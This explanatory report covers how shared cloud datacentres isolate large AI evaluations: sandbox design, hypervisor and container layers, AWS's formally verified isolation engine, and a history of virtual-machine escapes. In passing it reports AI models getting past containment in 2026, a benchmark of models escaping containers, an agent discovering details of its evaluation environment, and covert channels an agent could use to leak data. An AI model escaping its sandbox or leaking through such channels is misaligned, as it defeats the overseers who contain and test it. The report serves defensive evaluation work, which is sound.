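# Isolating Large-Scale AI Evaluations in Shared Cloud Datacentres

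## How a shared AI cloud runs an evaluation

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Developers run evaluations before they release a model, and so do public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Many of these tests now concern agents, which are models that work on a task over many steps by writing code, running it, reading the output and trying again. In a cybersecurity test, that code may well be an attack, so the evaluator runs it in an evaluation sandbox, a closed environment from which it should not be able to affect anything else.

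A cloud datacentre is a building full of servers that a provider rents out. A tenant is a customer whose work shares hardware with other people's work. Separate teams inside one company also count as tenants. Isolation is whatever keeps tenants, and the programs of a single tenant, from reaching one another. A small evaluation can do without most of it, because it can run on a few computers in a locked room with no cable leading out. Large evaluations need more computing power than such rooms usually hold, so evaluators run them in datacentres alongside other work. How much isolation they can count on there depends first on what they share and with whom.

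### Inference and sandboxes

An agent evaluation has two parts, which normally run on different machines. The first is inference, in which the model computes its next output from its input. Inference runs on accelerators, which are chips (mostly GPUs) specialised for neural network arithmetic. Their memory holds the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. The second part is the sandboxes, which run on ordinary processors and hold the files, programs and practice targets that the agent works with.

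A third program, which needs little computing power, passes messages between the halves. It sends the task to the model, takes the command out of the model's reply, executes it in the sandbox and returns the output to the model. It repeats this until the agent finishes or uses up its budget. AISI publishes a program of this kind, Inspect. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes a design in which Inspect stays outside the sandbox and sends commands into it, so the weights never have to be where the untrusted code is. The Chinese developer DeepSeek makes the same separation in its network. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform for training and evaluation that treats the GPU servers as trusted and the sandboxes as untrusted, with a single gateway as the only permitted path between them.

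The model and the sandboxes have different neighbours. An evaluator who reaches a model through its developer's public interface shares the accelerators with that interface's other customers. One who hosts the weights on rented servers may have those servers to themselves, but still shares the building's network and storage. Sandboxes are usually much more crowded. In production traces from Amazon's sandbox service, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Sandman* that waiting for the model took up 74–91% of a sandbox's lifetime. Giving each sandbox its own processor would mean paying for processors that are mostly idle, so operators put many sandboxes on each server. DSec has run about 380,000 sandboxes at once on some 160 servers, or roughly 2,400 per server.

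There is a strong incentive to pack many sandboxes onto each machine, because they can be a large part of an evaluation's cost. *TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculated the cost of running the agent benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0 with three OpenAI models. Processor time and memory for the sandboxes made up 16% of the total cost for one model and 74% for another, and inference made up the rest.

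### The layers from processor to provider

A tenant may share some layers of a datacentre and have others to itself. The lowest layer is the processor. A server processor has dozens of cores that run programs side by side and share some fast memory, so two tenants' programs can leave traces in the same circuits. These traces can give rise to side channels, which are unintended leaks of a victim's data through shared hardware. The next layer is the accelerators, which providers often rent out in whole servers of eight. Jobs can also share a single accelerator. DSec, for example, has one mode in which several small jobs use the same GPU and another in which one job reserves it.

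The host is the physical server and its own software. The most powerful piece of that software is the kernel, the part of the operating system that controls the hardware. A hypervisor divides a host into virtual machines and keeps them apart. Each virtual machine, or guest, has its own kernel and behaves like a separate computer. A container is lighter: it packages a program with the files it needs but uses the kernel of the machine it runs on, so a single flaw in that kernel can be enough for code to escape the container.

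For agents that run code they have written, *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) recommends stronger isolation than a standard container provides. One option is gVisor, which places a second kernel, running as an ordinary program, between the container and the host. Another is Kata Containers, which runs each container or small group of containers in a lightweight virtual machine. DeepSeek uses microVMs for security-sensitive tasks. These are small virtual machines with few emulated devices, so they start quickly and have a small attack surface. They also take up more of a server's resources than containers do, and one DSec server can hold up to 3,200 containers but only 800 microVMs.

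Operators also nest these layers. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes running containers inside larger virtual machines, with more than 2,500 containers per server. In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) nested the layers for safety. Their benchmark, SandboxEscapeBench, tests whether a model can break out of a container, so they put every container inside a virtual machine, which still encloses a model that escapes its container.

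Amazon's service takes the opposite approach. Code from the model runs with full administrator rights inside a container that shares a kernel with other workloads. Yan and colleagues explain that giving each sandbox its own microVM would have required either servers without the provider's hypervisor or virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. They explicitly do not claim protection against a malicious neighbour. This design may be reasonable for a company training its own models on servers shared only by its own teams, but it is unsuitable for an evaluator testing a model's hacking ability on servers shared with strangers.

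Some of the cloud's systems serve many servers at once. The network connects sandboxes, accelerators and everything else. Storage holds weights, results and the template files from which sandboxes start; in DSec, several groups of servers use one file system. The provider's management system checks who may start a workload, chooses a server for it and deletes the workload when it ends. A tenant can rent whole servers and still share all of these systems with other tenants. A shared service is a system that several otherwise separate workloads can reach, typically a login system or a package mirror (a local copy of a public software library).

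Even a nearly closed sandbox can reveal some of these layers. AISI placed an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in a sandbox that allowed connections only to internal proxies for language models, and asked it to find out what it could about its environment. According to AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, the agent identified AISI's name, the cloud provider and the hardware in use.

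### Why evaluations need so much computing power

The models are large. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) puts the published weights of Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, at about 1,560 gigabytes. Split across 32 accelerators, that is nearly 49 gigabytes each, not counting the working memory that inference needs. Smaller models still need several chips. *The GPU Needs an Operating System* (2026) reports measurements of Kimi K2 Thinking, at 554 gigabytes, on eight GPUs with 96 gigabytes each. Storing the weights at lower precision reduces the memory needed, but the requirement can remain large. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a minimum serving memory of 646 gigabytes for that model at 8-bit precision and 370 at 4-bit. AISI's public guide to building an evaluation platform, the AISI Engineering Playbook, includes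 supercomputer-scale inference for the largest open models as one of its five layers.

Each attempt can also be long. Developers measure a model's reading and writing in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Marchand and colleagues first allowed each model 2.5 million tokens per attempt on SandboxEscapeBench, and later gave newer models 100 million. They ran each of the benchmark's 18 tasks five times, so at the higher limit a model could use up to 9 billion tokens over 90 attempts. *Risky-Bench* (2026), a safety test of agents on everyday tasks, used about 150 million tokens for some 1,000 runs of one agent, and its researchers needed no accelerators of their own. A single SandboxEscapeBench attempt at the higher limit may use two thirds as many tokens as all those runs combined. The large limits matter because success in the benchmark's original runs rose with the number of tokens,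 so a low limit would have understated what the models could do.

Agents behave differently from one run to the next, so evaluators also repeat each task to average out the differences. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that the most expensive run on a coding problem generally cost twice as much as the cheapest run on the same problem. Evaluators repeat tasks for many models and many versions of each. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions evaluations that run hundreds or even thousands of times.

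Anthropic first searched 141,006 runs for cybersecurity evaluations in which its model Claude might have had internet access, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It later widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, which included training and other internal work. The runs that had gone wrong each lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. Nobody reads that many records by hand, and a company that produces them needs many sandboxes open at once. A single training or evaluation job on DSec can request up to 32,000 sandboxes.

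### What an air gap takes away

An air-gapped facility has no network connection to outside systems. This is stricter than running a sandbox without internet access. The practices Anthropic published in August 2026 for cybersecurity evaluations call for a hardened sandbox with no internet by default and one permitted outside connection, to the model's own interface. The datacentre around that sandbox remains connected to outside networks.

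An air gap removes that last connection too. The weights have to be brought into the facility, which rules out any model offered only over the internet. Evaluations also lose access to live websites and third-party tools. AISI notes that many of its evaluations need such outside services, for instance to study how an agent reacts to hostile web pages. OpenAI's technical report on a July 2026 incident describes the compromise the company had intended before then. Each run would have a separate container and get software packages from an internal mirror, and some workloads would get web pages through a centrally controlled cache. An air-gapped facility could keep the mirror if somebody copied the packages in beforehand.

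Network isolation can also change the results of ordinary tests. Yan and colleagues graded 500 supposedly correct reference solutions to software problems under different conditions, and blocking outgoing traffic changed the verdict on 11 of them. That is about 2%, few enough to repair task by task, but an evaluator who did not check would blame the model for failures caused by the blocked network.

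The hardest limit on an air-gapped evaluation is size, because it can use only the accelerators that someone has bought and installed inside the gap. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that purpose-built facilities with strict partitions and data diodes (devices that let data through in only one direction) could be built today with proven technology. RAND designed them chiefly to protect models from the intelligence services of hostile states, which is a different task from containing a dangerous agent.

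### Outward, inward and sideways

Isolation can fail in three directions. It fails outward when code in a sandbox reaches the host, another tenant or the internet. Containment means keeping the evaluated model and its code from affecting anything outside the evaluation. Models at OpenAI and Anthropic got past containment in 2026.

An inward failure is a breach of confidentiality in which another tenant, or the provider itself, reads the weights, the test questions or the results. Stolen weights are an obvious loss to the developer. The harm from leaked questions is harder to notice, because a later model may train on them and then pass a test that is no longer valid.

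In a sideways failure, one run affects another within the evaluation. A reused sandbox may contain files from the previous run. Runs can also interfere by competing for the same processor. Li and colleagues compared benchmark scores under reserved resources with scores on an overbooked host and found that some went up and others went down. The evaluator gets a wrong score even though no one has broken in and no data has leaked out.

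An isolation measure that works in one direction may be useless in another. A hypervisor, for example, stops a guest from reading the host's memory, but because it manages the guest's memory, it can ordinarily read all of it, and so can whoever controls the host. Confidential computing prevents this by using hardware encryption and access control to keep a workload's memory from the server's owner, but it does not limit what the guest can send out.

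Amazon's engineers found the same asymmetry in their network. Earlier deployments blocked outgoing traffic from some sandboxes but required no credentials for incoming commands. In a live check, an unrelated workload on the cluster ran commands inside them. Such access could have changed a score in a sandbox used for grading. The service now requires a separate access token for each sandbox and filters incoming connections.

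| Measure | Outward | Inward | Sideways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual machine around each sandbox | Keeps code off the host, barring a flaw in the hypervisor | Keeps other tenants out, but not the provider | Separates files and memory, but not speed |
| Block on outgoing traffic | Closes the direct route to the internet | Does not stop incoming connections or the provider | Helps only if it also covers shared services |
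| Confidential computing | No help | Hides weights and questions from the server's owner | Little help |
| New sandbox for every run | No help | No help | Removes leftovers from earlier runs |
| Reserved processor and memory | Stops a run from starving other tenants | No help | Keeps timings comparable |

### An invented example

This example is invented, but its proportions fit the published figures. An evaluator rents 128 accelerators, eight in each of 16 servers, for two weeks. It also runs 2,000 sandboxes at a time on ordinary servers in the same datacentre. Other customers use the datacentre throughout.

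Running 128 accelerators for two weeks uses about 43,000 accelerator-hours. If the model is the size of Kimi K3 and each copy takes 32 accelerators, the 128 accelerators can hold four copies. If each run lasts a day, the 2,000 sandboxes produce 28,000 transcripts over the two weeks.

The number of servers needed to run the sandboxes is far less certain. Amazon's standard sandbox has 8 gibibytes of memory, with no overbooking, and 21 of them fit on one of the server types it uses. At that density the evaluator needs 96 servers, while at DeepSeek's highest density for microVMs it needs three. Packing the sandboxes that densely increases the potential damage from a virtual machine escape, in which code in a guest gains access to the host or to another guest. One escape could expose some 800 runs instead of 21.

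Failure is possible in all three directions here. Code in any of the 2,000 sandboxes may escape. The provider administers the servers that hold the four copies of the weights in memory. However many servers the evaluator rents, its runs probably all use the same package mirror, login service and storage.

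## What an isolation guarantee is and which ones have been proved

An isolation guarantee is a claim that specifies an attacker, a property that the attacker cannot break, and a trusted computing base, meaning all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the claim to hold. This gives an evaluator something to check, unlike the words "strong" and "secure" that cloud providers often use to describe their isolation. For example, a provider might claim that code in one customer's virtual machine cannot read the memory of another customer's, provided that the hypervisor, the processor and its firmware all work correctly. The same provider may offer no guarantee against its own administrators.

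### Four grounds for a guarantee

The evaluator also needs a reason to believe the claim. That reason can be a contract, a design description, testing or certification, or a mathematical proof. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, offers all four for its Nitro System, the hardware and software that run its customers' virtual machines. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) describes them together.

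The contract is AWS's service terms, which restrict its staff's access to customers' machines. If AWS breaks the terms, the customer has a legal claim. The terms do not make a breach technically harder, though, and a customer may never find out about one.

In a design description, the provider explains how the system works and why an attack on it should fail. According to AWSInsider (2024), AWS wrote that its employees have no mechanism to access a Nitro virtual machine or the data a customer sends to an accelerator. AWS said this covers both servers with Nvidia GPUs and servers with its own Trainium chips. The customer has to trust that AWS built what it described.

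Testing and certification add an outsider's judgement. The security company NCC Group reviewed Nitro's architecture in 2023 and, by Wilson's account, affirmed all of AWS's security claims. The review is some evidence for those claims, but an architecture review doesn't involve attacking the running system. Even thorough tests cover only some of the states a system can reach.

A mathematical proof covers every situation, but only for a model of the system. If the real machine behaves differently from the model, the proof may not apply to it. A proof can also cover fewer machines than weaker kinds of evidence do. For example, AWS's design description includes GPU servers, but AWS has not announced that its proof covers them.

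### The confinement problem

Most security mechanisms are a form of access control, in which the system checks each request to read or change something against a list of permissions. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a problem that access control does not solve. A customer wants to run somebody else's program on confidential data. The program needs the data to do its job, so the customer has to grant access, but the program could then pass the data on to the program's owner.

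An evaluator is in much the same position as Lampson's customer. Code from the model needs the test's files and practice targets, and the evaluator wants nothing to leave the sandbox except through the evaluation program.

Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three groups:

- Storage channels are files or other stored data that the confined program can write and an outsider can read.
- Legitimate channels are outputs that the program must have, such as the bill for its services, in which it could encode a few bits.
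- Covert channels are effects that nobody intended for communication, such as the load a program puts on the machine.

A covert channel may be very slow, but Lampson noted that two cooperating programs can use one reliably as long as its effect is not zero.

Forbidding the program to call any other program would be enough to confine it. Lampson rejected this rule as impractical because even ordinary requests to the operating system count as calls. He instead proposed transitivity, the rule that any program a confined program calls must be either trusted or confined too. The customer would decide in advance what goes into the bill and the covert channels, and the operating system would enforce this, slowing the program down if necessary. Lampson warned that enforcement might require a lot of resources and suggested limiting a covert channel's capacity as a less demanding alternative. Steven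 Lipner was more pessimistic in 1975. Lecture slides from Portland State University (2007) quote his view that closing the covert channel seems to impose "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty".

Confinement is harder than access control because the designer needs a complete list of everything that one program can affect and another can observe. Lampson doubted that there was a rigorous way to find every such channel, even in moderately complex systems. Failures are also hard to notice, since a program that leaks data can still return correct results.

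Covert channels matter less for containment than for confidentiality because they need a cooperating program at the receiving end. An agent could use one to send a test question or an encryption key to an accomplice, but it would need a normal network route to attack an ordinary server that is not listening on the covert channel.

### Non-interference

In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer precisely defined what it means for no information to flow, a property they called non-interference. For example, a machine might have a public and a private register (storage slot), with an observer who can see only the public one. Program A sets the public register to 5 and doubles the private number. Program B sets the public register to 1 if the private number is odd and to 0 if it is even.

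Each program is run on two machines that look the same to the observer but hold different private numbers, 6 and 7. After Program A, both machines show 5, so the observer learns nothing. After Program B, one shows 0 and the other shows 1, so the observer can tell which machine holds the odd number. A check for reads of the private register would not detect this leak, because the observer never read the register.

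Write s ≈ t if the observer cannot tell the states s and t apart. A system has the property if, for every such pair,

s ≈ t implies step(s) ≈ step(t).

If this holds for one step, it holds for any number of steps, because each step begins with two states that still look the same. The condition compares two runs, so watching one run cannot establish it.

Whether a program passes depends on what the observer can see. Suppose Program A also waits a second whenever the private number is odd. The public registers still match, so it passes if the observer sees only registers. An observer with a clock would learn whether the number is odd, as they would from Program B.

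Strict non-interference can also forbid harmless behaviour. For example, lecture slides from Purdue University note that it rules out sending an encrypted message, because the message depends on the secret text. Proofs about real systems usually handle this by listing permitted exceptions, known as declassification. The slides also note that Bell–LaPadula, a classic access-control model, is generally weaker than non-interference because it does not stop covert channels.

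### The Nitro Isolation Engine

The most important proof for cloud customers concerns the Nitro Isolation Engine, the part of AWS's hypervisor that keeps virtual machines apart. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* describes it as the critical component of the first formally verified hypervisor in a commercial cloud.

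From 2017 the Nitro Hypervisor handled isolation along with many other jobs, including running device drivers and AWS's own features. It was too complicated to verify easily, and AWS had not designed it with proofs in mind, so its engineers moved the isolation work into a small new program. They based it on the separation kernel, an idea John Rushby introduced in 1981. A separation kernel enforces the boundaries between compartments but leaves other software to define them.

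The rest of the hypervisor still decides when to create a virtual machine, how much memory it gets and when it runs, but it can no longer carry out those decisions by itself. For anything that touches a guest's data, it must send a request to the engine, which checks the request before acting. The engine also controls the translation tables that determine which physical memory each guest can reach (Mulligan, 2025, *Nitro Isolation Engine*). This makes the trusted computing base smaller, because a flaw elsewhere in the hypervisor should no longer be enough to expose a guest's memory.

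AWS wrote the engine in a restricted form of the programming language Rust and verified it with Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant that checks each logical step mechanically. In a 2026 conference talk, Chong, Dockins and colleagues listed three classes of property:

- Functional correctness means that each verified operation does what its specification requires and always finishes. The proof also rules out memory errors and crashes during these operations.
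- Confidentiality means that a guest's state stays hidden from an observer of the system's actions, apart from permitted declassification. This is a form of non-interference.
- Integrity means that operations on one virtual machine do not affect the private state of another.

The specifications are very detailed. One covers a request from a virtual processor to switch itself on. The processor must already be on to make the request, so the engine has to return a particular error code and leave everything else unchanged. The specifications also require the engine to wipe a guest's memory before reusing it.

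Mulligan put the models and proofs at about 260,000 lines in December 2025, and they had reached about 330,000 by June 2026. Much of an earlier version was specifications of the processor, the code and the security properties, according to Northwest Quantum Nexus' *Isabelle/HOL*. An ordinary laptop could check that version in half an hour. The line count fairly reflects the effort involved, but it is a poor measure of how much of the system the proof covers.

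The first servers with the engine became generally available on 10 June 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 M9g and M9gd general purpose instances are now available* (2026). They use AWS's Graviton5 processor, and the engine is always on. InfoQ's *AWS Graviton5 Reaches General Availability with 192 Cores* reports that M9g servers cost 9% more than the previous generation and deliver 25% more computing performance, so customers pay no obvious premium for the proof.

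### What the Nitro proof leaves out

The proof assumes that the hardware and the Rust compiler work correctly, as Saidi states in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*. The isolation could therefore break without contradicting any theorem if the processor had a fault or if a compiler error made the running program differ from the verified code.

The proof does not yet cover the whole engine either. Saidi says it currently covers the calls that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. Chong and colleagues add power management, some utility calls and part of the handling of memory faults and other interruptions. They list PCI device management and the virtual interrupt controller, which delivers signals from devices to guests, as important areas still to be covered. PCI is the standard connection for network cards, fast disks and accelerators.

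AWS does not list timing among these properties, but addresses it through server design. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* explains that customers never use the same processor core or its dedicated fast memory at the same time. Most machine types keep their cores while they run. On a cheaper type, customers can take turns on a core, and the hypervisor clears it between them. Some sizes can still share part of a larger cache with a neighbour. These precautions are sensible, but the evidence for them is AWS's description of its design.

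The theorems show that the engine prevents unauthorised reading and changing of guests' private data, but only for the operations verified so far, and only if the hardware, compiler and model are right. AWS goes further on its product page for the new servers, promising "mathematical certainty" that customers' workloads are isolated from each other and from AWS operators. Outsiders had limited means of checking the proof at launch, because AWS had published its general proof tools but only planned to make the engine's source code and proofs available to third parties.

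None of the products that AWS has named as having the engine is an accelerator server. Techzine's *AWS deploys Graviton5 for memory-intensive workloads* lists the general-purpose M9g, the C9g for heavier computing, the memory-heavy R9g, and versions of the first two with local disks, all of which are ordinary processor servers. Servers with AWS's Trainium accelerators use a Graviton chip as their main processor, so the engine could be added to them in future. Haranas (2026), in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*, reported that AWS launched the accelerator Trainium4 and a new Nitro generation on 1 December 2026, but the launch alone does not establish that the engine covers either. Even if AWS installed the engine on Trainium servers, the current proof would not cover the management of the accelerators, because they are PCI devices.

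For an AI evaluation, the proof helps protect the sandboxes but not the model's weights on the accelerators. The theorems also concern virtual machines, so an evaluator who puts 100 containers in one verified virtual machine gets better protection between those containers and other customers, but the containers get no added protection from each other. In November 2026, AWS introduced a service that gives each container workload its own microVM. The service cannot pass a GPU through to the workload, according to InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026). It uses Firecracker, a separate program that the Isabelle theorems do not cover.

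### seL4 and protected KVM

AWS modelled its work on seL4, a microkernel (a very small operating system kernel) whose developers completed their first Isabelle/HOL proof in 2009. That proof was similar in size to AWS's. Northwest Quantum Nexus reports that the developers have observed no bugs in the verified code, although they still need to test the rest and any assumptions they cannot formalise. This is encouraging for Nitro, whose engine is much newer.

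On some processors, seL4's proofs go further by covering the compiled program, so users do not have to trust the compiler. Researchers have also proved a form of non-interference for seL4, though again the proof excludes timing. But seL4 runs mostly in specialised and embedded systems, and an evaluator cannot readily rent a large cloud built on it.

Google's protected KVM (pKVM) is a hypervisor for Android devices. It is meant to keep a guest's memory private even from an attacker who has taken over the main Android system, a stronger attacker than a malicious neighbour. In August 2025, Google announced that pKVM had achieved SESIP Level 5, the highest level of a security certification scheme for connected devices. That level includes testing for resistance to highly skilled attackers. The evidence for pKVM's isolation is therefore a certification, and it covers a phone hypervisor, not servers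 full of accelerators.

### How official frameworks grade separation

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) publishes 14 principles for choosing a cloud service. Under the third, separation between customers, a malicious or compromised customer should not be able to access or affect another's service or data. This principle specifies an attacker and a security property, but the trusted computing base depends on the service. The NCSC expects customers to find out who they share a service with and to satisfy themselves that the separation is good enough. It does not give separation a numbered grade. An early edition of the guidance listed ways to gain that confidence, including the provider's own assertion, contractual commitments and independent testing.

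RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) defines five numbered security levels according to which attackers a developer could probably stop from stealing a model's weights.

| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Approximate budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Up to $1 million |
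| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-level institutions | Up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions | Up to $1 billion |

The scale makes it much easier to discuss the attacker. Without it, "secure against other customers" could mean secure against a hobbyist with a rented server or against an intelligence agency that rents one under a false name, which is a much higher standard.

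The levels are about theft of weights, so they do not measure containment. They also describe what a whole organisation, including its staff and buildings, could probably withstand, so a proof about one hypervisor cannot show that an organisation meets a given level.

### Testing the claim "our sandbox has no internet access"

This sentence appears to be a guarantee, but all three parts are missing. The attacker could be a program that tries to download a file by mistake, or a capable agent with full administrator rights that is looking for a way out. The property could be that the sandbox has no direct route to the internet, or that nothing inside can send information there by any route.

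Under Lampson's transitivity rule, any program that a confined program calls must be either trusted or confined as well. Suppose the sandbox can reach only an internal package mirror, which fetches missing packages from the internet. The sandbox has no direct internet access, but its requests can still cause traffic outside, so the evaluator must either trust the mirror to prevent misuse or confine it too. The same applies to a login service, a web cache, the connection to the model, and anything those systems can call.

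The trusted computing base therefore includes the network filter and its settings, every service the sandbox can reach, and the hypervisor or kernel that stops code from changing the filter. The Nitro proof would cover only a small part of this. A perfectly isolated virtual machine can still have an open internet connection if its owner gives it one.

A usable version would be longer: "Code with administrator rights inside the sandbox cannot send data to any address outside the evaluation network, directly or through a service it can reach, if the hypervisor, the network filter and the package mirror work correctly and have the listed settings." The evaluator should also give the evidence for this claim, such as a dated test by an outside team, and repeat the test when the settings change. This version does not cover incoming connections or covert channels to neighbouring programs, which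 would need separate claims.

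## Virtual machine escapes and the record since 2007

Researchers have published virtual machine escapes since at least 2007, and attackers used some in 2025. Cloud providers still rely on virtual machines to separate their customers, so an evaluator needs to know where this boundary tends to fail and how long a flaw can go unnoticed.

### How a hypervisor separates guests

A hypervisor divides the server's memory between guests and gives each guest devices such as a disk and a network card. In many clouds it also depends on the host's kernel. A mistake in the memory handling, the devices or the kernel can break a guest's isolation.

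Each guest numbers its memory pages from zero. The hypervisor keeps a table for each guest that translates these numbers into real locations in the server's memory, and the processor uses the table whenever the guest reads or writes. Page 5 of one guest might be real page 9,001, while page 5 of its neighbour is real page 20,417. The first guest cannot reach real page 20,417 because its table has no entry for that page. If an entry points there by mistake, the processor still follows it. On AWS's Graviton5 servers, the Nitro Isolation Engine controls these tables.

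A program on the host emulates most of a guest's devices, meaning that it imitates the hardware. This program must process whatever the guest sends, including malformed requests that no ordinary driver would make. If it mishandles one, the guest may be able to change its memory and take control of the program.

KVM, the hypervisor built into the host's Linux kernel, manages the guests' memory tables and processor time, while a separate program emulates most of their devices. An attacker who takes over the device program gets only that program's rights, which the host can restrict. A flaw in KVM can give an attacker control of the whole host, including every other guest on it. *Арендовал виртуалку* (Antipov, 2026) calls this the main danger of ITScape, a KVM flaw that Hyunwoo Kim published in June 2026.

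### QEMU and Firecracker

QEMU is the general-purpose program for emulating devices on Linux. It can imitate many kinds of computer, including old ones, so it contains code for floppy drives, sound cards and other hardware that a cloud server never needs. Firecracker, which AWS wrote for small, short-lived workloads, emulates only a handful of devices.

Agache, Brooker and colleagues, who built Firecracker, reported in 2020 that QEMU had more than 1.4 million lines of code and Firecracker about 50,000. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) counted 85,000 lines in Firecracker, still only about 6% of QEMU's size in 2020. AWS also wrote Firecracker in Rust, a language that prevents many common memory errors. Firecracker limits itself to 55 kinds of request to the host kernel, so an attacker who took it over would still have few ways to go further.

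However, Firecracker and QEMU both normally run on KVM. Agache and colleagues counted about 120,000 lines of KVM code, so KVM is probably larger than Firecracker. Replacing QEMU with Firecracker removes most of the code that emulates devices, but none of KVM. The change would have protected a host from VENOM, a 2015 flaw in QEMU's emulated floppy drive, but would not by itself have helped against Januscape, a KVM flaw from July 2026. Krčmář reported in *Januscape* that an attack on that flaw needs no cooperation from QEMU or any similar program.

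### The record since 2007

The table covers the best-known cases. "Undetected" is the time between the flaw entering the code and its fix. "None" in the last column means nobody has publicly reported an attack.

| Date | Case | Layer that failed | Undetected | Who was exposed | Time to fix | Real attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Ormandy's study | Emulated devices and processor instructions | Varied | Users of several products, including QEMU and VMware | Varied | None |
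| 2009 | Cloudburst | Emulated video card | Not known | VMware customers | Fix came out before the public talk | None |
| October 2014 | Xen reboots | Emulated interrupt controller in the hypervisor | About 3.5 years | Customers on shared Xen hosts | Large clouds had about a week before publication | None |
| May 2015 | VENOM | QEMU's emulated floppy drive | About 11 years | Many KVM and Xen hosts | About 2 weeks | None |
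| March 2025 | VMware ESXi flaws | Hypervisor and its device code | Not known | Organisations running ESXi | Attacks came before the fix | Yes |
| July 2025 | NVIDIA Container Toolkit | Software that connects containers to GPUs | Not known | Shared GPU servers running containers | About 2 months | None |
| May 2026 | ESXi at Pwn2Own Berlin | Hypervisor | Not known | ESXi hosts with several tenants | Contest allows vendors 90 days | None |
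| June 2026 | ITScape | Emulated interrupt controller in KVM | About 2 years | KVM hosts with Arm processors | Fix came 4 days before the public record | None |
| July 2026 | Januscape | KVM's memory mapping | Almost 16 years | Intel and AMD hosts with nested virtualisation | Fixed kernels came 15 days after the fix | None |
| November 2026 | CVE-2026-99312 | KVM's memory mapping | Almost 4 years | AMD hosts with nested virtualisation | 27 days from report to fixed kernels | None |

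In 2007, Tavis Ormandy of Google sent large amounts of random and malformed input to the virtual machine products of the time. None withstood his tests, and he found several flaws that would have let an attacker escape the virtual machine. Two years later, Kostya Kortchinsky of the security company Immunity demonstrated Cloudburst, a complete escape from VMware's software.

The 2014 flaw was in Xen, the hypervisor that AWS then used. It let a guest read a small amount of memory belonging to the hypervisor or to other guests. AWS rebooted just under a tenth of its servers within a few days, to finish before the Xen developers published the flaw. VENOM was a flaw in QEMU's floppy drive code and had been there since 2004. Cloud servers included that code even though almost nobody uses a floppy drive in one. DigitalOcean, the provider at the centre of the November 2026 case, published a notice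 the week the flaw became public, *Update on CVE-2015-3456, aka the VENOM Security Vulnerability* (2015).

The ESXi flaws of March 2025 are the only ones in the table with confirmed use by real attackers. After Microsoft reported the flaws, Broadcom, which owns VMware, published fixes and said it had information that attackers were already exploiting the flaws. An attacker needed administrator rights in a guest, and an agent in an evaluation sandbox often has those rights from the start.

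In May 2025, the security company Wiz demonstrated a container escape that used a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, and NVIDIA published a fix in July. The escape did not breach a hypervisor, but it matters for AI evaluations because the toolkit is standard software on GPU servers. If several tenants had run containers on one such server, only the container boundary would have separated them.

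At the 2026 Pwn2Own contest in Berlin, where researchers attack fully updated products for prizes, Nguyen Hoang Thach of STARLabs SG won $200,000 for an ESXi escape. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) lists it with an add-on for running code across tenants. Another researcher could not get an ESXi attack working in the time allowed, so the escape was far from routine. The prize is well within the $1 million that RAND allows for one operation by a cybercrime group in its third security level, although a prize is only a rough guide to what an attack costs. An evaluator who wants to stop such groups should still assume that some of them could obtain an escape from a fully updated hypervisor.

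The early failures were mostly in emulated devices, whereas the KVM flaws of 2026 were in the kernel. Escapes through the kernel are fairly new to the public record. *An EPYC escape* (jake, 2021) quotes Felix Wilhelm of Google's Project Zero, who believed that his 2021 escape was the first published KVM escape that did not rely on flaws in programs such as QEMU. Small device programs like Firecracker are therefore a good defence against the kinds of failure seen up to 2015, but a weaker one against those of 2026.

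The absence of known attacks is only modest evidence that none took place. *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that nobody has published a way to detect past attempts to exploit the flaw. An attacker who only read memory might have left no trace.

### Why nested virtualisation matters for evaluations

Nested virtualisation lets a guest run its own virtual machines. The host's hypervisor must then combine two layers of memory translation, one from the inner guest to the outer guest and one from the outer guest to the real memory. This needs more code, and Krčmář reported that it makes KVM fall back on older memory-mapping code even on processors with modern hardware support.

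Januscape and CVE-2026-99312 both require nested virtualisation, as do other flaws from 2026. VirtFusion's *Zapscape (CVE-2026-64561)* describes another flaw in KVM's memory mapping, which entered the kernel around 2020 and which the Linux developers fixed on 21 July. The Hacker News' *New Linux Kernel Flaw Gives ARM64 KVM Guests Read-Write Access to Host* (2026) covers a September flaw that exposed host memory on Arm servers and also required nested virtualisation. However, VirtFusion's *ITScape (CVE-2026-46316)* explains that ITScape did not depend on nested virtualisation, so updating the kernel was the only practical remedy.

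Evaluators need nested virtualisation if they want to run each sandbox in its own microVM on ordinary rented virtual machines. The extra layer makes it harder for an agent to escape its sandbox, but nested virtualisation can weaken the boundary around the rented machine.

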